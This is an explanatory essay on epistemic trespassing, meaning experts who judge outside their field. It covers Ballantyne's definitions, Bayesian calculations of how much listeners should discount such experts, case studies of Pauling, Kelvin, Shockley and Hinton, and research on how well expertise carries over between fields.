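# Epistemic trespassing: experts who speak outside their field, and how audiences discount them

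## What is epistemic trespassing?

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert passes confident judgement on a question outside their own field. The usual example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who told the public that large doses of vitamin C would treat cancer. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named the practice in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018); Tom Nichols had earlier called it cross-expertise poaching in a book on expertise. The subject belongs to epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief, but it also matters in practice because nobody can master more than a few subjects and people rely on experts for the rest. An expert's word is usually less reliable outside the subject they have mastered.

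People complained about epistemic trespassing long before it had a name. In Plato's *The Apology of Socrates*, Socrates tells an Athenian jury how he tried to disprove an oracle that had declared nobody wiser than he was. He questioned the politicians, who had the best reputations, and found them nearly the most foolish. Almost any bystander could explain the poets' work better than the poets could. The artisans knew many fine things that he did not, as he had expected. But because they were good at their work, they believed "they also knew all sorts of high matters", and Socrates says this overshadowed the wisdom they had. He decided he was better off as he was, with neither their knowledge nor their ignorance.

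Strictly speaking, only the artisans in this story are trespassers, because only they had real expertise to overextend. The poets also thought their verse made them wisest in other things, but Socrates does not credit them with knowledge even of poetry, which he attributes to inspiration. A good potter deserves to be believed about pots, but a listener who has learned to believe the potter has to notice when the subject changes. As Ballantyne points out, Socrates himself did not necessarily have to trespass to expose someone's ignorance. He could lead a man into contradicting himself, and spotting a contradiction may not require knowledge of the man's trade.

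### Fields and experts

Ballantyne defines trespassers as experts in one field who move into another, where they are not competent, "and pass judgment nevertheless". The definition depends mostly on the words "field" and "expert", which he uses in a slightly special way.

A field is a set of questions that people answer with a shared body of evidence and skills. It can be far narrower than a university department. Medicine contains many fields, so a heart specialist with firm views on skin cancer may be as much an outsider to that field as a chemist would be. The boundaries between fields are often blurry. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for example, work on some of the same questions with different tools.

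An expert has both enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert can still be wrong. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert in the physics of his day, even though later physicists rejected many of his views. Experts can also disagree with each other, and they don't need an answer to every question, since part of their competence is knowing which questions are open. Credentials are separate from expertise in this sense. When people call someone an expert on a whole discipline, they are mostly describing a social standing, which a person can have without the evidence and the skill.

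Anyone below that threshold in a field is a novice in it, including experts in other fields. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that this holds even when the two fields are closely related.

Novices can hold good beliefs about a field by trusting the people in it, so a chemist who repeats what cancer specialists have found is not trespassing. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, says explicitly that reaching a conclusion by accepting someone else's testimony does not count as judging the matter. The chemist would be trespassing if they read the trials, weighed them personally and overruled the specialists.

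### Hybridized questions

Trespassing can be harder to recognize when a question belongs to more than one field, as many do. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the Cretaceous-Paleogene extinction, which killed off the dinosaurs other than birds about 66 million years ago. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it. A palaeontologist may know exactly which species disappear from the fossil record and still be a novice about how a sudden change in the oceans would have affected them.

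A question can be hybridized even when people from only one field are working on it, and it can become hybridized while they work. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers in the English-speaking world treated free will as a matter for conceptual analysis and tested their principles against thought experiments. Then neuroscientists reported unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and experimental philosophers began to study what influences people's verdicts on the thought experiments. A philosopher who was working within their own field on the question "Are we free?" in 1970 could be trespassing on it forty years later without having changed fields or opinions.

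This is why Ballantyne thinks the problem is common among ordinary researchers, not only among celebrities. He also hypothesizes that deans and grant agencies encourage it by funding interdisciplinary work.

He sorts trespass into three types, according to what the expert is missing from the other field:

- Both the evidence and the skills. Pauling's critics would put him here, on cancer.
- The evidence only. A statistician might be quite able to judge a drug trial but not have read the trials.
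- The skills only. A lawyer preparing a case might have read every trial and be unable to tell a sound one from a botched one.

The statistician can fix the problem with a few weeks of reading, but the lawyer needs training. The lawyer is also probably harder for an audience to catch, because people who can cite all the studies sound as if they understand them.

The economics writer Noah Smith objects that this account takes the boundaries between fields for granted. His example in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion) is Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist whom Ballantyne lists as a trespasser on religion. By then, Dawkins had made religion his main subject for at least a decade and no longer did biology. Smith asks why Dawkins is still an outsider, and why the subject belongs to philosophers of religion when clergy, sociologists and anthropologists study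 it as well. He worries that a group can gain a reputation for expertise largely because its members vouch for one another, which he calls squatting.

Ballantyne can accept part of this objection. He lists "Is there a God?" among the hybridized questions, so a philosopher of religion who knows nothing of the relevant science may be trespassing too. And since expertise in his sense consists of evidence and skill, ten years of work on religion could have made Dawkins an insider, though his critics say it did not. The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because somebody has to judge whether the evidence and skill are there, and the people best placed to do that are those already established in the field. This matters less in chemistry because, as Smith says, real experts can make things happen with chemicals and cranks cannot. Philosophy and literature have no such test, so their disputes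 over who is trespassing can go on more or less indefinitely.

### Who is not a trespasser

Some writers use the term more widely. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, also apply it to untrained people who reject what experts tell them, and Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, apply it to anyone without expertise who voices an opinion based on their own assessment of the evidence. In the 2018 article Ballantyne sets laypeople aside, and Levy gives the layperson's version a separate label because trespassers are by definition experts. The narrower sense is the useful one for thinking about audiences, because an eminent physicist with a theory about vaccines, unlike a layperson with the same theory, has earned authority that an audience can discount.

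The pseudoexpert is different again. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) defines one by four conditions: the person wants non-experts to regard them as an expert in some domain; acts as such experts do, answering the public's questions; is unable or unwilling to do that job properly; and does all this while better-qualified people are available. The paper's opening case is Stéphane Bourgoin, whom the French media treated for decades as the authority on serial killers. He had invented his FBI training, a wife who had been murdered, and a career as a professional footballer.

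Bourgoin was an impostor, but the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson is not one when he makes dismissive remarks about philosophy. As Fuhrer and colleagues observe, he does not present himself as a philosopher, so he fails their first condition for pseudoexpertise. They do expect most pseudoexperts to trespass as well. That seems too strong if a trespasser must be a real expert in some field, because someone like Bourgoin has no field to leave. A pseudoexpert can also have real training. Fuhrer and colleagues class the microbiologist Didier Raoult as a pseudoexpert over his continued promotion of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. They argue that he was more interested in spreading his own ideas than in giving the public a fair picture of the scientific consensus, not that he lacked training.

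Pundits comment on all kinds of subjects, often with great confidence, but they usually present themselves as well-informed generalists who can see past the narrowness of specialists. They may still be unreliable, but they don't claim authority based on expertise in another field.

An expert may look into another field's questions without trespassing. Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion on it, and allows that investigating can be proper even when a confident opinion would not be. He also allows experts to make conditional claims. For example, a geologist can say "if the palaeontologists are right that the extinctions were sudden, then a slow cause is unlikely" without judging whether the extinctions were sudden.

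### The discount

Listeners must decide how far to believe an expert who speaks outside his or her field. The discount is the reduction in the weight they give a claim because the speaker is outside that field. Levy's reason for it is that an expert can be sincere, skilled and well-motivated and still lack the competence to assess the particular claim.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much to discount an expert who speaks outside their field. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time outside it (figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple). The adviser asserts something the listener had thought 20% likely. How likely should the listener now think it is?

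Imagine a hundred such claims, of which 20 are true and 80 false. In the home field the adviser asserts 18 of the 20 true ones and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 false ones. That makes 26 assertions, 18 of them true, so belief should rise from 20% to about 69%. Outside the field the adviser asserts 12 of the true claims and 32 of the false ones. Now only 12 assertions in 44 are true, and belief should rise to about 27%. In symbols, with $p$ for the listener's starting belief and $r$ for the adviser's rate of being right:

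$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The listener starts at odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the adviser asserts a claim when it is true than when it is false. That ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, within the adviser's field and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, outside it. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes’ factor*, defend this ratio as the best measure of what a piece of evidence is worth. By that measure, the adviser's word loses five-sixths of its value outside the field, a much larger loss than the drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% suggests.

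A listener who doesn't notice that the adviser has left their field ends up 69% confident in the claim, when only 27% is warranted. Even after discounting, the outsider's word still raises belief a little. It would count against the claim only if the adviser were wrong more often than right. Satta suggests the figure could also be lower because the listener may suspect that no qualified expert was willing to say the same thing. The calculation above leaves out this extra evidence.

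The calculation also assumes that the adviser misses true claims at the same rate as endorsing false ones, but real advisers may lean one way. Suppose an outsider endorses 95% of true claims and 75% of false ones. Over equal numbers of true and false claims, this person is right 60% of the time, yet their endorsement should raise the listener's confidence only to 24%. A more cautious outsider who endorses 25% of true claims and 5% of false ones is also right 60% of the time, but that person's endorsement should raise the listener's confidence to 56%. The right discount therefore depends on how readily the speaker endorses claims as well as how often the speaker is right, and Ballantyne describes trespassers as neither timid nor self-doubting.

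Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare several Bayesian accounts of how to treat a source that may be unreliable, and find that they differ subtly in their assumptions and behaviour. Even the simplest version is difficult to apply, because the listener often cannot tell whether the question falls within the adviser's field, particularly when it is hybridized. A listener who thinks the odds are even should treat the adviser as right 75% of the time and move to about 43% confidence in the claim. That is much too low if the adviser turns out to be in-field, and too high if not.

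## What happened when eminent specialists spoke outside their field?

Real listeners never see an adviser's accuracy rates, so they have to decide how much the adviser's reputation is worth on the question at hand. Linus Pauling had one of the best reputations in science when he spoke about cancer, as did Lord Kelvin when he spoke about the age of the Earth, William Shockley about race and Geoffrey Hinton about the future of radiology. All four were at least partly wrong, but they went wrong in different ways and their audiences treated them differently.

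### Linus Pauling on vitamin C

Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for working out how atoms bond to form molecules. He was not a physician, but around 1970 he began telling the public that vitamin C prevented colds. According to *Vitamin C and cancer* (2009), he claimed that most people would catch 45% fewer colds if they took 1,000 milligrams a day, more than ten times the usual recommended intake. He then worked with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon who thought the vitamin might stop tumours from spreading by blocking an enzyme.

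In 1976 Cameron and Pauling published a comparison of 100 terminal cancer patients who had received about 10,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day with 1,000 patients who had not. According to *The Vitamin C Cancer Study That Started It All*, the treated patients survived for more than 200 days on average and the others for about 50. Cameron and Pauling concluded that the vitamin was "of definite value in the treatment of patients with advanced cancer".

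Cameron and Pauling picked their comparison patients after the fact, a method cancer researchers already knew could mislead. They also counted survival from the day a doctor judged the patient beyond treatment. If Cameron's patients were judged untreatable earlier in their illness than the others, they would live longer after that day even if the vitamin did nothing. The standard remedy is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so that the two groups start out alike. Cameron knew this, but he explained in *Vitamin C and Cancer* that, as the only surgeon in a fairly small hospital, he would have needed a decade or more to find enough similar patients.

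Some doctors believed the result, and two hospitals in Japan tried the treatment. *Prolongation of survival times of terminal cancer patients* (1982) reports that at one of them, 55 patients on high doses survived for an average of 246 days, against 43 days for 44 patients on low doses. Unless patients were assigned to doses at random, this comparison has the same weakness as the original. Ballantyne says that vitamin C manufacturers also bankrolled Pauling's campaign and made fortunes from supplements.

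Most cancer specialists were sceptical of the chemist Linus Pauling's claim that high doses of vitamin C could help treat cancer, but the Mayo Clinic tested it in two randomized trials. The first, published in 1979, gave patients with advanced cancer either 10,000 milligrams a day or a placebo, and the survival curves were practically the same. *Vitamin C Pills Put to the Test for Cancer* mentions one remarkable recovery, a man on the placebo who had end-stage pancreatic cancer and was still alive five years later.

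Pauling objected that most of these patients had already received chemotherapy, which could have damaged the immune defences he expected the vitamin to strengthen. The Mayo doctors therefore ran a second trial on patients who had not received it, and in 1985 they again reported no benefit. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

One of the objections to the Mayo trials has held up better. Cameron's patients received vitamin C by infusion for about ten days before they switched to taking it by mouth, and infusions raise blood levels much higher than pills can. Researchers have gone back to testing infusions for this reason, but by 2010 they still did not know whether these had any useful effect on tumours. But Pauling was telling the public to swallow vitamin C, which remains a popular supplement, and the Mayo trials tested oral doses.

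### Lord Kelvin on the age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, helped to found thermodynamics, the physics of heat. In 1862 he used it to calculate how long ago the Earth had solidified. He assumed that it began as molten rock, became solid throughout and had been cooling ever since. The temperature in a mine rises with depth, and on his assumptions that rise gets gentler as the planet cools, so its present steepness gives the age:

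$$t = \frac{T^2}{\pi\,\kappa\,G^2}$$

Here $T$ is how much hotter the molten rock was than the surface is now, about 3,900°C. $G$ is the rise in temperature with depth, about 36.5°C per kilometre. $\kappa$ is the rate at which heat spreads through rock, about 37 square metres a year. These values give 98 million years. Kelvin allowed for up to 400 million years because the measurements were uncertain. By the 1890s he had lowered his estimate to between 20 and 40 million.

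Geologists thought the Earth was much older than Kelvin did. They had measured great thicknesses of sedimentary rock and knew roughly how slowly rivers deposit such sediment. But they had no theory of the Earth's interior to set against Kelvin's.

Historians disagree about how far geologists deferred to Kelvin on the age of the Earth. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) describes the geologists' opposition as virtually unanimous. An abstract from the *2007 GSA Denver Annual Meeting*, a Geological Society of America conference, says that Kelvin's fame kept people from examining his assumptions until 1894. Both can be true, since a geologist could reject Kelvin's answer without being able to find the mistake. Some geologists also deferred for a while. Archibald Geikie, a leading British geologist, accepted about 100 million years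 and objected only when Kelvin lowered the figure again.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake. In a solid Earth, heat can escape only slowly, by conduction through rock, and in 100 million years the cooling would have reached only about 100 kilometres down. The Earth's centre is more than 6,000 kilometres down, so nearly all of the planet's heat would still be inside. Perry pointed out that if the deep interior could flow, it would keep carrying heat up to the base of the crust. The rise in temperature with depth near the surface would then stay steep for far longer, and the Earth could be much older than Kelvin had estimated. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, describes Perry's version as a solid shell 30 miles thick over a well-stirred interior, which gave an age of two or three billion years.

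The conference abstract says Kelvin avoided discussing Perry's criticisms, which is not quite fair. Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and in 1895 *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* answered that point with new measurements that found no such effect. But Kelvin's reply dealt with conduction, and a flowing interior would have invalidated his estimate even if he was right about that.

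The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. England and his co-authors say that adding heat from radioactivity inside the Earth to Kelvin's solid model would have left his answer about the same, so the popular story that he went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity is a myth. Geologists had rightly resisted Kelvin's conclusion, but they missed Perry's argument, which would have vindicated them. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* says that Perry's idea could have advanced the study of the Earth considerably if geologists had understood it.

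### William Shockley on race and intelligence

Shockley was a physicist who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's profile *William Shockley*, his interest in heredity began with a newspaper story about a man with a reported IQ of 65 who had thrown acid at someone, and whose mother, with an IQ of 55, had 17 children. Shockley concluded that the least intelligent people were having the most children. He later argued that Black Americans were genetically inferior in intelligence, and he proposed paying people with below-average IQs to undergo voluntary sterilization.

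Most geneticists had once shared Shockley's view that the races differed mentally by heredity. *Geneticists and Race* (Provine, 1986) shows that they believed this in the first quarter of the twentieth century and still did by the Second World War. By Shockley's time, geneticists had a much clearer idea of how little the evidence could show. Richard Lewontin gave the best-known illustration in 1970. If someone sows half of a mixed bag of seed in good soil and half in poor soil, genes explain why some plants are taller than others within each plot, but the difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil. In the same way, evidence that genes influence IQ within a group cannot establish why two groups have different averages.

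Shockley got a hearing largely through the National Academy of Sciences, which had elected him as a physicist. He asked it to back research on heredity and intelligence, including a study of "disadvantaged children" adopted from what he called "improvident backgrounds", according to *Racial Studies* (1967). He kept asking, and after what *Academy group will review Shockley notion* calls a "closed-door shouting match" at Dartmouth College, the academy set up a committee to consider his proposals. He also had some support from professional intelligence researchers, most prominently the psychologist Arthur Jensen.

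Others discounted him openly. Time wrote that he was "not an acknowledged expert" in biology and genetics. The molecular biologist Richard Goldsby debated him at the University of Virginia in 1975 and argued that differences in IQ had largely social origins, as Vassar's *January 27, 1982* (1982) records. Law students at Harvard protested until the organizers cancelled another debate. Their protest is weak evidence that they discounted him for speaking outside his field, because they had good reason to object to his claims whatever his qualifications.

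Shockley's campaign badly damaged his reputation, and geneticists never adopted his position, but they had trouble settling the wider argument. In 1976 the Genetics Society of America, then the world's largest society of geneticists, published a resolution that found no convincing evidence either way on whether races differ genetically in intelligence. Many people expected it to be decisive, but Serpico (2021) reports in *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* that it had surprisingly little influence.

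### Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

Hinton is a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

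Part of this was within his field, since he knew as much as anyone about how quickly neural networks were improving at recognizing images. But whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on what radiologists do all day, how many scans patients would want if scans became cheaper, and who may legally sign a report. Radiologists and health economists knew about these things. Radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that in the United States, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

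Other AI researchers found the forecast plausible. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, can be seen nodding in the video. The economist Joshua Gans, who was also in the room, recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that he found the argument compelling, but he went on to list five roles that would still need a human. Medical students had the most at stake. A radiology trainee writing in The New Republic knew at least a few who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. When *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* surveyed 281 students, about 10% said AI would change their choice of specialty, 34% said perhaps and 57% said no.

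In 2026, the United States had about 10% more radiologists than in 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and that 7,469 job postings were open in May 2026, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that demand was still strong in November 2026, but the shortage of 600 people in their headline is of the technologists who take the scans.

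Training has expanded as well. The 2026 figures from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, add up to 1,239 entry posts in diagnostic radiology, of which hospitals filled 1,214. In 2022 they filled 1,128 of 1,129. The number of applicants has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of people who run radiology training programmes. Fear of AI could be part of the reason, but these figures don't separate it from other causes. If Hinton's remark caused the drop, it is strange that programmes still filled all but one post in 2022, six years after he made it.

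Hinton's forecast about images has been more accurate than his forecast about jobs. In September 2025, radiologists were 83% accurate on the first version of a test called Radiology's Last Exam, while the best AI model was only about 30% accurate. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models had nearly matched radiologists' accuracy by the second version, in 2026. They still trailed when the scoring penalized confident mistakes. The best model scored 758 points out of 2,000, and the radiologists scored 988.7. Hinton was wrong that it would take five years, but on accuracy alone he was close to right about ten.

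Hinton blames two mistakes for the rest. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says he had not realized demand for scans was elastic, meaning that people want many more of them when they get cheaper. If AI halves the time it takes to read a scan and hospitals then do twice as many, they need just as many radiologists. He says he had also based his idea of the job on a single former student, who disliked dealing with people and had found a post where he only read scans. He still expects AI to end up reading nearly all scans.

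### Hinton on call centres

In the same interview, Hinton made a new prediction about jobs. He said call centres differ from radiology because demand for them is not very elastic, so AI "will replace all of them". In support, he said that call centre staff are poorly trained, badly paid and often don't know the right answer.

The interviewer questioned this, citing what he had heard from companies that work on AI for customer service. Call centres used to keep calls short because staff had so many simple requests to get through, such as password resets. Now that AI handles those, the companies say, staff spend longer on the remaining calls and do more for the business. This information came from inside the industry, and Hinton did not claim to have any like it, but people who sell the software have an interest in saying that it won't put anyone out of work. The interviewer added that he didn't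 know what would happen.

The radiology part of the interview circulated again on social media in September. In the opinion piece *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) asked why anyone should trust politicians and activists who want to restrict AI if Hinton could be so wrong about a field next to his own. That takes the discount too far, because Hinton's mistake is a reason to doubt his forecasts about jobs but very little evidence about whether other people are right about regulation.

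Nobody knows yet whether the call-centre prediction is correct. Hinton had learned from his earlier mistake, since he now asked whether demand was elastic before predicting job losses. He had picked up the right question from economics, but answering it requires data on call centres, and he offered none.

### Ignorance and wrong assumptions

These cases differ in whether correcting one or two assumptions would have rescued the argument. Kelvin's argument needed only one correction. If he had assumed that the Earth's interior flows beneath a thin shell, rather than being solid, the same physics of heat would have given an age in the billions of years. Most of Hinton's argument would have survived too, since combining what he said about images with elastic demand and the rest of a radiologist's work gives roughly the view he holds now.

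Pauling's argument for vitamin C had no comparable part worth saving. His main evidence was the comparison between the two groups of patients, which was badly designed. Shockley is a little harder to place, because his conclusion also rested on an assumption, that what explains differences between individuals also explains differences between groups. But geneticists had a standard answer to that assumption, and it undermines his whole case instead of just adjusting the result. I therefore think both men were closer to being simply ignorant of the other field, or at least to refusing to learn from it.

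A specialist in clinical trials could find the weakness in Pauling's evidence by reading the paper. Someone who checked Kelvin's mathematics, however, would have found no mistake and become more confident in a false conclusion. Kelvin's error was an assumption about the Earth's interior, which no geologist in 1862 knew enough about to correct him. He could safely have claimed that if the Earth is solid throughout, it is less than 400 million years old, which is the kind of conditional claim Ballantyne allows.

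### What famous cases cannot show

These stories show that brilliant people can be badly wrong outside their field. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people remember the mistakes of eminent specialists and forget their sensible remarks.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose eminent scientists make 1,000 confident remarks outside their fields, and 100 of them are wrong. If people keep retelling one in ten of the wrong remarks and one in 300 of the right ones, ten errors and three successes become famous. Errors then make up 77% of the famous cases, although the scientists were wrong only 10% of the time.

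Writers also tend to reuse the same few examples. Besides the four here, they often mention Frederick Seitz, a physicist who disputed the science on tobacco and climate; Luc Montagnier, a virologist who made discredited claims about DNA and water; and Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who gave a jury misleading statistics. Outsiders who turned out to be right, such as Alfred Wegener on continental drift and Luis Alvarez on the extinction of the dinosaurs, usually appear instead in stories about lone geniuses whom the establishment ignored.

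Choosing famous cases also biases the sample toward trespassing that is easy to recognize. Ballantyne suggests that subtler trespassing is sometimes more dangerous because it is harder to notice. These four cases are poor evidence about subtler ones, such as a chemist misjudging the statistics in a grant application.

The stories also don't show that leaving the field caused the error. In 1953 Pauling proposed a structure for DNA with three strands instead of two, though he was perhaps the world's leading expert on the shape of molecules. Hinton's five-year estimate for reading scans was also wrong, and it concerned the part of the question he knew best. Some of what looks like the effect of trespassing may therefore be overconfidence that these experts would have shown on any subject. To separate the two, researchers would have to collect experts' judgements before anyone knew the answers,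 and score the same people both inside and outside their fields.

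## How much worse do experts judge outside their field?

Experts usually judge less well outside their field, but the difference ranges from very large to almost none. Ballantyne thinks that trespassers who reach the truth have mostly been lucky. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political forecasters inside and outside their own fields. Most of the other evidence is less direct and comes from experiments on how people reuse what they have learned, and from the publishing records of scientists who changed topic.

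### What carries over

Psychologists call it transfer when a person successfully uses knowledge or skill in a setting other than the one where they learned it. Near transfer is to a similar setting, as when someone who usually drives a car drives a rented van. Far transfer is to a very different setting, as it would be if playing chess improved someone's business decisions. Experimenters have found near transfer much more often than far transfer.

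Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they defined "far" differently. A new setting can differ from the old one in subject, physical location, time elapsed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and whether they write, speak or use their hands. Barnett and Ceci also wanted researchers to specify what was supposed to transfer, since a fixed procedure may carry over less well than a general principle. Pauling's turn from molecules to cancer patients was a large change of subject and also a change of purpose, from doing research to giving the public medical advice.

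An experiment that Charles Judd described in 1908 is the classic evidence for the value of principles. Schoolboys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims where he sees the target will miss. Judd explained this to one group and left the other to learn by practice. With the target 12 inches down, both groups did about equally well, because even the boys who knew the theory had to practise their throws. Then Judd raised the target to 4 inches below the surface. The boys who knew why they had been missing adjusted quickly, while the others kept making a correction that was now too large. Judd published few figures, but Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated the experiment with air rifles in 1941 and also found that the boys who knew the theory did better, though only modestly.

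Applying a skill to a target that has moved eight inches is still near transfer, because the new task closely resembles the old one. An expert who enters a new field may have a sound principle but lack the facts needed to apply it. This was roughly Kelvin's situation when he estimated the age of the Earth.

Historians provide a better test because their many specialisms share a method. In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud while they studied documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American War of Independence. Four of the historians specialized in American history. The historians also took a quiz drawn from a school textbook, with questions such as "What was the Quebec Act?" Wineburg reports in an article for the American Historical Association that three of the four Americanists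 knew most of the answers and the fourth got less than 60%. The other four historians averaged 35%, and two of them, a medievalist and a specialist in Asian history, scored below 20%.

Those historians still understood the documents much better than the students did. They considered who had written each one and compared the accounts, while the students got lost in the details. In Ballantyne's terms, they had the skills but lacked the evidence, some of which the documents supplied. It seems wrong to call their success luck. They were also hardly trespassing, because historians in the study kept doubting and qualifying their interpretations. The students settled on an interpretation quickly and rarely went back to it.

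Eight historians are too few to give a reliable figure for the loss, and Wineburg notes that two of them had not yet finished their doctorates. In a later study, Wineburg watched two historians read documents about Abraham Lincoln's views on race. The one who knew less about Lincoln was confused at first, but kept questioning the texts and reached roughly the understanding the specialist had started with. This is encouraging evidence of what a careful outsider can do with time and the right documents, but it is little evidence of how well an outsider can answer a reporter's question on the spot.

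### Scientists who change topic

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature, looked at what happens when scientists move away from their earlier work. They used about 26 million papers, and measured each move by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's earlier papers cited:

$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

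Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists how many times the earlier papers cited each journal, and $\mathbf{b}$ lists the same counts for the new paper. The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if none of the journals overlap. Suppose a scientist's earlier papers cited a heart journal 8 times and a statistics journal 6 times, and the new paper cites the statistics journal 6 times and an economics journal 8 times. Only the statistics journal overlaps, so the top of the fraction is 6 × 6 = 36. Each list has a length of √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the bottom is 10 × 10 = 100 and the pivot is 1 − 36/100 = 0.64.

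Hill and colleagues then checked how often papers became hits, meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers with the largest pivots. The penalty appeared in almost every area of science and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Hill and colleagues tested whether changing topic itself hurts scientists or whether scientists whose work is going badly are simply more likely to change. They looked at scientists who had moved because of outside events. Some had relied on a paper that was later retracted, and others had switched to COVID-19 when the pandemic began. These scientists also faced substantial penalties.

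A reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, praised the data but was less sure about the explanation. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer could account for some of the pattern. It also questions measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and says the paper should have further explored the benefits of pivoting.

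A bigger problem with using the pivot penalty to measure judgement is that citations show how much attention a paper gets, and a correct paper may get very little. If researchers in the new field ignore a newcomer they have never heard of, part of the penalty comes from the audience's discount rather than the quality of the work. But the penalty may also understate how much worse experts judge when they comment on television about another field. A scientist who publishes in a new field has usually spent months on the subject and had the result checked by referees, while a television commentator has done neither.

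### The rush to COVID-19

Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, searched Scopus, a database of research publications, and found that 720,801 authors had produced about 210,000 publications on COVID-19 by August 2021. They assigned scientists to 174 subfields according to what they had published most often. Every subfield, including fisheries, ornithology and architecture, had members who had written about COVID-19. One expert on solar cells had published on how the disease spread among healthcare workers.

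Scientists in fields close to COVID-19 were the most likely to publish on it. Among authors in emergency and critical care medicine, 37% had a COVID-19 publication, compared with 1.7% in physics and astronomy, or 5,364 people. Influential scientists also wrote about it more often than others. Of active researchers in the top 2% of their subfield by citations, 18.7% had done so, compared with 9.3% of all active, established authors in the database.

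Twenty-eight percent of authors published their COVID-19 work mainly in a subfield outside the three where they had published most during their careers, which is the most useful figure for estimating trespassing. Ioannidis later made a stronger claim in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, writing that most of the scientists who wrote about COVID-19 "ventured way beyond their expertise" and lacked even basic skills in the areas they entered. He also called most of the resulting literature low in quality.

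That goes further than the 2021 figures, since 28% is well short of most. The 28% could be too low, because a field in Ballantyne's sense can be much narrower than one of the 174 subfields. It could also be too high, because an architect who writes about hospital ventilation may be answering the part of the question that architects understand. Poor papers also don't prove that outsiders were to blame, since many people, including the epidemiologists, were working in a great hurry. To find out how much the outsiders added to the problem, someone would have to compare the errors in their papers with those in papers that specialists wrote equally fast.

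### Political forecasts

Tetlock's forecasting study comes closer to such a comparison. He collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, asking them about events both inside and outside their own specialism. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength, and the forecaster gave each a probability. Tetlock scored the forecasters on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if things they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and they discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't.

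In the political forecasting study that Tetlock published as a book in 2005, specialists did little better than people from other fields. Collins, reviewing the book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that neither years of experience nor working on one's own subject affected accuracy. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward were more accurate than the experts.

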